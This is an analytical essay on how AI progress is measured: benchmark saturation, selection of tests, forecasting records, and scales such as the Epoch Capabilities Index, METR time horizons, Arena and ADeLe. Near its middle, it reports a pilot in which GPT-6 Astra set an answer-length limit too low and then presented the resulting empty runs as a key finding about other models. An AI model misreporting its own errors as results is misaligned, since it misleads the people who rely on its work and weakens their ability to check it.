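| TruthfulQA | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Three of the five benchmarks have high saturation in the published column, but only one does in the last column. Their order is the same in both, and the study's own checks also found that rankings changed little even though most benchmarks moved to a different category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore better supported than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

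The index also leaves out half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top models are always near it. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are around 79 percent, which the paper describes as stagnation.

The study's findings on causes vary in strength:

- **Age.** High saturation affects 42.9 percent of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5 percent of those over five. The trend is not statistically significant by itself, though age was one of the two most consistent factors in a joint analysis.
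- **Size.** The other factor was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. The formula partly guarantees this, because more questions reduce SE.
- **Expert curation.** Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. But the crowdsourced tests were older on average, which makes the two effects hard to separate.
- **Public test data.** Hiding the questions made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

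### Saturation and human level

Models can reach human level on a benchmark long before it saturates, since saturation doesn't measure how models compare with people. On MMLU, models beat crowd workers while still getting more than half the questions wrong.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to different kinds of task. On most writing benchmarks, the top models' scores were close together and well below the maximum, while saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores near 100 percent. Majumdar suggests this is because writing has no single correct answer, but inconsistent grading could produce the same pattern. A flat curve on a writing test therefore doesn't show that models have matched good writers or that they are unable to.

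### Most benchmarks never produce a curve

A chart with a dozen curves leaves out nearly all of the available tests. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for images and language from Papers with Code. Only 1,935 had results from three or more dates, and 654 had enough data to sort their curves by shape. Those 654 produced 1,079 curves because some benchmarks use several scores.

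| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

Rapid saturation was common, but not the most common pattern. Progress on a benchmark may have levelled off because models reached the top of the scale, methods stopped improving, or researchers lost interest. Ott and colleagues scaled each curve by its own first and last results, without a human score, so a small total gain and a large one can look the same.

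Their data also have gaps. From a sample of papers, they estimated that Papers with Code contained only about a third of all record-setting results. Missing records could make a steady rise look like a sudden jump. The study also ends before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether saturation has sped up since then.

### Who chooses the tests

Which benchmarks enter the chart depends first on which ones researchers choose to use. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 22 percent appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. They also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets came from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones.

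AI companies then choose which scores to announce. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major developers. From this group, their study included only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, so even research on saturation starts largely from the companies' choices.

Stanford HAI, which compiles the AI Index, narrows the list further. The index's chart can include only benchmarks with a human score, and its eleven curves don't include Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath. The chart also omits the clock-reading test ClockBench, which has a human score and on which people did far better than models.

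Compilers also decide which result counts as the year's best. For OSWorld in 2025, the AI Index uses 66.3 percent, which is below the human score of about 72.4. Epoch AI first used the same figure in its review of forecasts and later changed it to 72.6. With the revised figure, the OSWorld curve would have crossed the human line in 2025.

Journalists often start with leaderboards. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, most outlets led with Claude Fable 5's record, according to Digital Applied, although the same release revealed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

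Some tasks never reach this stage because nobody has built a benchmark for them. Ott and colleagues had earlier asked what clinicians most wanted AI to do and compared the answers with existing medical benchmarks. The most urgent needs included help with documentation and administration, which no benchmark covered. Judging a patient record takes an expert's time, while a program can mark a multiple-choice exam in seconds. A chart of existing benchmarks therefore overrepresents tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models are also easier to train on these tasks.

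### Do benchmarks serve their makers?

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmarks increasingly serve the companies with the most money. High scores bring customers, trust and influence over research, so these companies have reason to shape the tests and exaggerate the results. One of its main examples is FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid to have created. The public learned of this only when OpenAI announced o3's record score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

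Their other example is Meta's Llama 4. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said that its results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The Llama 4 case is strong evidence of misleading reporting, because the admission came from a senior insider. The FrontierMath case shows a serious conflict of interest but doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark. That access can't explain the whole rise in scores, since Anthropic's model also did very well. Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such deals invalidate "the very idea of AI evaluation".

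Without shared tests, the public would depend even more on what companies choose to announce. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) makes this case for mathematics, quoting the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." AI systems have solved several open problems, but companies seldom disclose how many others they tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped.

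Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 conjectures in advance, all connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget and no human help, and a computer checks the proof. Of the first five models, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the others scored zero.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, or 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 25 percent includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. Only the 3 percent can be compared fairly between models, because it measures what one model did under known conditions.

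This test also has selection effects. Thomas Bloom chose unsolved conjectures for their interest and difficulty, so low first scores were almost certain. Epoch AI suggests that later comparisons could leave out conjectures solved before a model's training data ends. That would prevent models from copying published proofs, but it would also remove the easiest conjectures and lower scores.

### Forecasters who expected too little

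Forecasts offer a check on whether these problems justify discounting every steep curve. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

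Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. The corrected answers explain only part of the gap. Even if models could not have scored on any of the faulty problems, getting 94 percent of the remaining 58 percent right would have given them about 55 percent on the old test.

Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 gives a milder picture. It compares the median forecast with the best result at the end of the year.

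| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and too low for the other two. The reviews don't conflict, because they cover different people and periods. Neither supports the view that forecasters who trusted the curves generally expected too much progress.

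Some of the forecasts in Todd's review didn't involve benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, but filtered questions and faulty answer keys can't explain why the forecast was too low.

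## Scales that link different tests

Separate curves for each test can't show whether a model that scores 40 percent on a hard test is more capable than one that scores 90 percent on an easy test. Researchers have tried to put such models on one scale in at least four ways: estimating ability from many benchmark scores at once, measuring tasks by the time people need for them, asking people to vote between answers, and rating questions by the abilities they require. All four can compare recent language models, but none covers the image networks of 2012 or chess and Go programs. Using existing scores to link ImageNet to the newer tests would rank an image network from 2015 above a modern general model.

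### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number based on its scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which assumes that a model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more index points on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a steep slope, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a shallow one.

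A small example shows how the method compares models that never took the same test. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | Not taken | 50% |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 100, Model A has a capability of 100 and Model B, with 88 percent, has 120. Model B scored 12 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 20 points above Model B's capability, or 140. Model C's capability is therefore also 140, and the formula predicts that it would score 98 percent on the easy test. But if the hard test had a slope of 0.2, the same scores would put Model C at 130. One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so the method needs several models with scores on both tests.

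A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores fit the reported ones as well as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and also includes a range of plausible values for each model. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores and isn't assumed in advance.

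Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model's score can also change without the model being retested, because new results for other models change the whole fit (Epoch AI's *FAQ*).

The weakest links are between tests of very different difficulty. In a table that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, only five models have scores on both GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic test, and a set of mock AIME contest problems. They scored 82 to 92 percent on GSM8K and 1 to 7 percent on the contest problems. Because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, these scores show that the contest problems are much harder but not by how much. Estimating the gap therefore depends on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. To limit the problem, Epoch AI includes a model only if at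 least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, fall between 10 and 90 percent.

### The trend and the speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so the trend equals about 13 index points a year. Later results fit this trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by October 2026, 16 points above GPT-5, which came out less than 15 months earlier, in August 2025.

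Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This is weak evidence by itself, because when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. METR's time horizons show a similar speed-up in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that both measures could share the same flaw, since researchers build benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. Both also rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, which are the easiest for developers to train reasoning models on. Progress on such problems probably did speed up, but the two measures don't show that it sped up equally elsewhere.

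Another objection in the essay is that ten points near 100 and ten points near 140 count as equal steps only because of the formula. A different curve could fit many of the same scores but space the models differently. The order of models that are far apart would probably stay the same, but a claim that progress doubled in speed might no longer hold.

Models with similar index values can also have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 all have values of about 138 in Epoch AI's table, but they scored 36, 53 and 56 percent respectively on the mock AIME problems. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects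 which model ranks highest, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

### Placing people on the index

The index has no human baseline, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French research group, tried to add one. Its paper *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treats each group of people as another model and enters the group's benchmark scores into the same calculation. The table gives the results on the paper's original type of scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.81 in this version.

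| Group | Position | Main scores behind it | Date when the AI trend passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 72.4% on OSWorld, 96.8% on GSM8K, 40% on hard MATH problems | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, estimated 89.8% on MMLU | May 2025 |
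| Committee of experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on PRBench Finance | Not given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on GeoBench, 90% on hard MATH problems | October 2027 (forecast) |

These positions rest on very little evidence. The average person's position depends on two results, one barely above guessing, from different crowd workers. The expert's includes the MMLU figure that nobody measured. The "top performer" combines a leading player of a geography game with a mathematician who won three Olympiad gold medals. The forecast of October 2027 has an interval from May 2027 to March 2028, which leaves out any error in the top performer's position.

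The choice of tests matters even more. The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for AI. With those benchmarks included, average people ranked above domain experts. Difficulty in the index is based on how models perform, so anyone who solves a puzzle that models fail gets a high score, even if almost everyone can solve it. Crowd workers had taken many of the eight, while experts had mostly taken hard science exams.

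Removing such tests is reasonable for comparing technical skill, but it also removes many of the tasks on which people did best. The claim that "AI passed the average person in December 2022" therefore applies only to the remaining technical tests.

The lab later replaced the single scale with four, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-answering tests. Only 6 percent of the possible scores existed, so the calculation needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with these assumptions, six of ten runs on the same data placed the best models above the average person on puzzles, and four placed them below. More human test results would settle this better than a more elaborate formula.

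### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the organisation graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely give the model the task. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. Their index values were also close, at 164 and 166.

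The next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, did not fit the pattern. They roughly tied at the top of the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models in November, found that Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

If the work trial were another benchmark in the index, with a slope between WeirdML's and ARC-AGI's, the gap between 65 and 82 percent would equal 4 to 11 index points, or roughly four to ten months of progress at the frontier. A buyer who chose between the two models by their index values would have missed that difference.

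The trial covers a small number of tasks at one organisation, and people graded the work by hand, so another employer could find a smaller gap or the reverse order. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Dropping it keeps the trial focused on unsolved work but lowers the average score.

A model that meets 65 percent of the requirements may be less than 65 percent of the way to automation, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who knew the subject had to notice the mistake before the rest of the work was useful.

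Splitting the index by subject shows some of the differences between models. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software version. These subject scores are more useful than the overall score for choosing a model, and a trial on the buyer's own tasks is more useful than either.

### METR's time horizon

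METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Human working time is easier to grasp than an index point. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with a test of about 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and computer security. The tasks took people anywhere from a few seconds to more than a working day.

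METR timed skilled people in more than 800 attempts at these tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful times.

For each model, METR then fits an S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

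Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the chance is 50 percent. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the horizon for 80 percent success is roughly four times shorter than the one for 50 percent, which corresponds to a β of 1. A model with a one-hour horizon would then have these chances:

| Length of task for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
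|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do an hour of someone's work unsupervised. It also doesn't mean the model works for an hour, since it may finish in minutes.

METR first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks, which put the doubling time for models since 2023 at about 131 days, or a little over four months. Over three years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours at the slower rate and about 330 hours at the faster one.

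Critics object that the tasks are mostly about software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR replied with an analysis of nine benchmarks from several fields, and Margondai and colleagues report that the doubling rates were broadly similar. This supports the claim that horizons are also growing quickly in other fields. A model's horizon can still be hours in one field and minutes in another, even if both double at the same rate, so the analysis doesn't give a single horizon for all work.

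Human timing is a second difficulty. The people METR timed were skilled but usually new to the particular task. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a one-hour task for a newcomer could take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. METR argues that models also start without that background, so newcomers are the right comparison and the horizon shouldn't be read as an experienced employee's working time. Timing newcomers instead of maintainers changes every horizon. It also changes the doubling time if newcomers are slower by a larger factor on longer tasks, but not if the factor is the same for all lengths.

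The estimates also become less certain as models get close to completing the longest tasks in the test. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said it didn't believe the upper figure reflected the model's real ability, but that it had too few long tasks to rule it out. Adding longer tasks would help, but each requires paying skilled people for days of work, and some of those people will fail.

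### Do the index and the time horizon agree?

Ho and colleagues compared the two scales and found that index capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. An R² of 1 would be a perfect prediction. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so combining tests helped. The fitted relationship is:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

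For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this gives a horizon of about three hours. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text gives about five.

The agreement is useful but easy to overrate, because newer models are better at almost everything and any two reasonable measures of progress will therefore rise together. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a better test, since the shared upward trend couldn't produce the match. The conversion could also change as models improve. Epoch AI says only that 5 index points corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index began.

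### Arena: votes between two answers

Arena doesn't use an answer key. Its visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Arena has no fixed list of questions for models to master, so its scale doesn't saturate the way an exam does.

The AI Index describes a 49-point rating gap as 3.4 percent. This percentage, like the Index's others for Arena, is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Elo formula, a 49-point lead gives an expected score of 0.57, so the higher-rated model should get about 57 of every 100 votes, with ties counted as half. Someone who compared the two models only a few times would hardly notice the difference. It would take about 200 direct votes between them to clearly distinguish this result from an even split.

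In April 2025 The Leaderboard Illusion, a critique by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies. Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The critique also found that the largest companies' models received far more of the votes and conversations, which developers can use to learn what visitors ask and like.

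Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing before release was public and open to all developers, and that private tests help companies find the version people prefer. They disputed some of the critique's figures and argued that any boost from luck in the private tests wouldn't last, because a released model keeps collecting new votes.

The operators are right about luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions against equally good opponents. On average, the luckiest version would score about 13 points too high if each version received 3,000 votes, and about 40 points too high if each received 300, which is almost as much as the gap that the AI Index reported. New votes would gradually remove the advantage in either case.

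But visitors do like some versions more than others, so choosing the most popular one produces a real gain on Arena that will persist as new votes come in. The gain may come from a friendlier tone or neater formatting, with no improvement in accuracy. An Arena rating is therefore good evidence of what its visitors prefer but much weaker evidence of whether answers are right, especially when visitors couldn't check them.

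### ADeLe: rating the questions first

Lexin Zhou and colleagues used a different method, called ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels). They gathered 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had a language model rate each one on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The model followed written descriptions of the levels, which start at 0. For most kinds of knowledge, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. People rated a subset of the questions to check the model's ratings against their own.

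A model gets a separate ability value for each demand, equal to the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it correctly answers 70 percent of the level-3 reasoning questions and 30 percent of the level-4 ones, its reasoning ability is about 3.5. Each value is based only on questions where no other demand has a higher level.

This avoids two weaknesses of the Epoch index. A model's values don't change when someone tests other models, because the ratings of the questions stay fixed. And a puzzle that is easy for people doesn't count as demanding merely because models fail it. The profiles also predicted success on individual questions about as well as other methods or better, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of question, which is good evidence that the ratings measure something real.

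The method still depends on the language model that rates the questions. If its ratings omit a difficulty, such as a misleading phrase, the error affects every tested model's values. ADeLe can also attribute a failure to the wrong skill when a question needs more than one. For example, if a question needs level-4 mathematics and level-3 chemistry, and a model fails because of the chemistry, ADeLe counts this as a failure in mathematics.

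The first version also has only text questions rated level 5 or below, and published results for 21 models, none from the Claude family. The best of those models have already passed level 5 on every group of demands, so the highest values depend on how reliably they answer questions well within their ability. Adding harder questions would extend the scale without changing the old values, which is not guaranteed with the index or Arena.

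### Can these scales include ImageNet, chess and Go?

The index could accept ImageNet accuracy, which is already a number between 0 and 1. But AlexNet and its successors can only label photographs, so they have no scores on language tests that would link ImageNet to those tests. Epoch AI's rule requiring scores on four benchmarks would also exclude them.

General models that accept images could link ImageNet to language benchmarks. One such model, GPT-5.4, matched 72.5 percent of ImageNet's official labels in a test by Volkov and colleagues. ResNet-152, from 2015, has a top-1 accuracy of 77.0 percent on nearly the same photographs. Because the formula gives a higher value to the system with the higher score, a ResNet-152 scored only on ImageNet would rank above GPT-5.4 in "general capability". Testing more general models on ImageNet wouldn't fix this, because ResNet-152 has only one skill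 to measure.

Chess and Go raise the same problem. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style results out of the index because the index requires scores between 0 and 1. A tester could produce such scores by having every system play a fixed set of opponents and recording the share of points it wins. Language models could play these opponents in addition to taking their usual tests. Stockfish would score close to 100 percent at chess and have no other results, so the index would either exclude it or place it far above every language model.

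Time horizons give equally odd results outside the work they were made for. The ImageNet annotator took about a minute per photograph, and AlexNet got 84 percent of the test photographs right with five guesses for each. Those figures would give AlexNet a horizon of more than a minute in 2012, while METR estimates a horizon of a few seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Deep Blue's 1997 games against Kasparov lasted hours, which would give it a horizon of several hours. Human time can rank tasks within one kind of work, but a minute of naming dog breeds and a minute of programming aren't equally hard for a machine.

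Arena can only compare systems that answer visitors' requests, which no chess engine or image network can do. To cover ImageNet, chess and Go, ADeLe would need ratings for visual demands and for the choices in a long game. Even then, ResNet-152 would have a value only for vision.

The same group of people could label photographs, play rated games of chess and Go, and sit language exams. Their results would show how hard each test is for people relative to the others, but not whether Stockfish is more capable overall than ResNet-152, because neither system can attempt the other's task. Narrower links are possible because language models can play rated chess engines, and general models can label ImageNet's photographs under the same scoring rule as the older networks. Those tests would compare old and new systems only at chess or at labelling photographs, since the older systems can't do other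 tasks.
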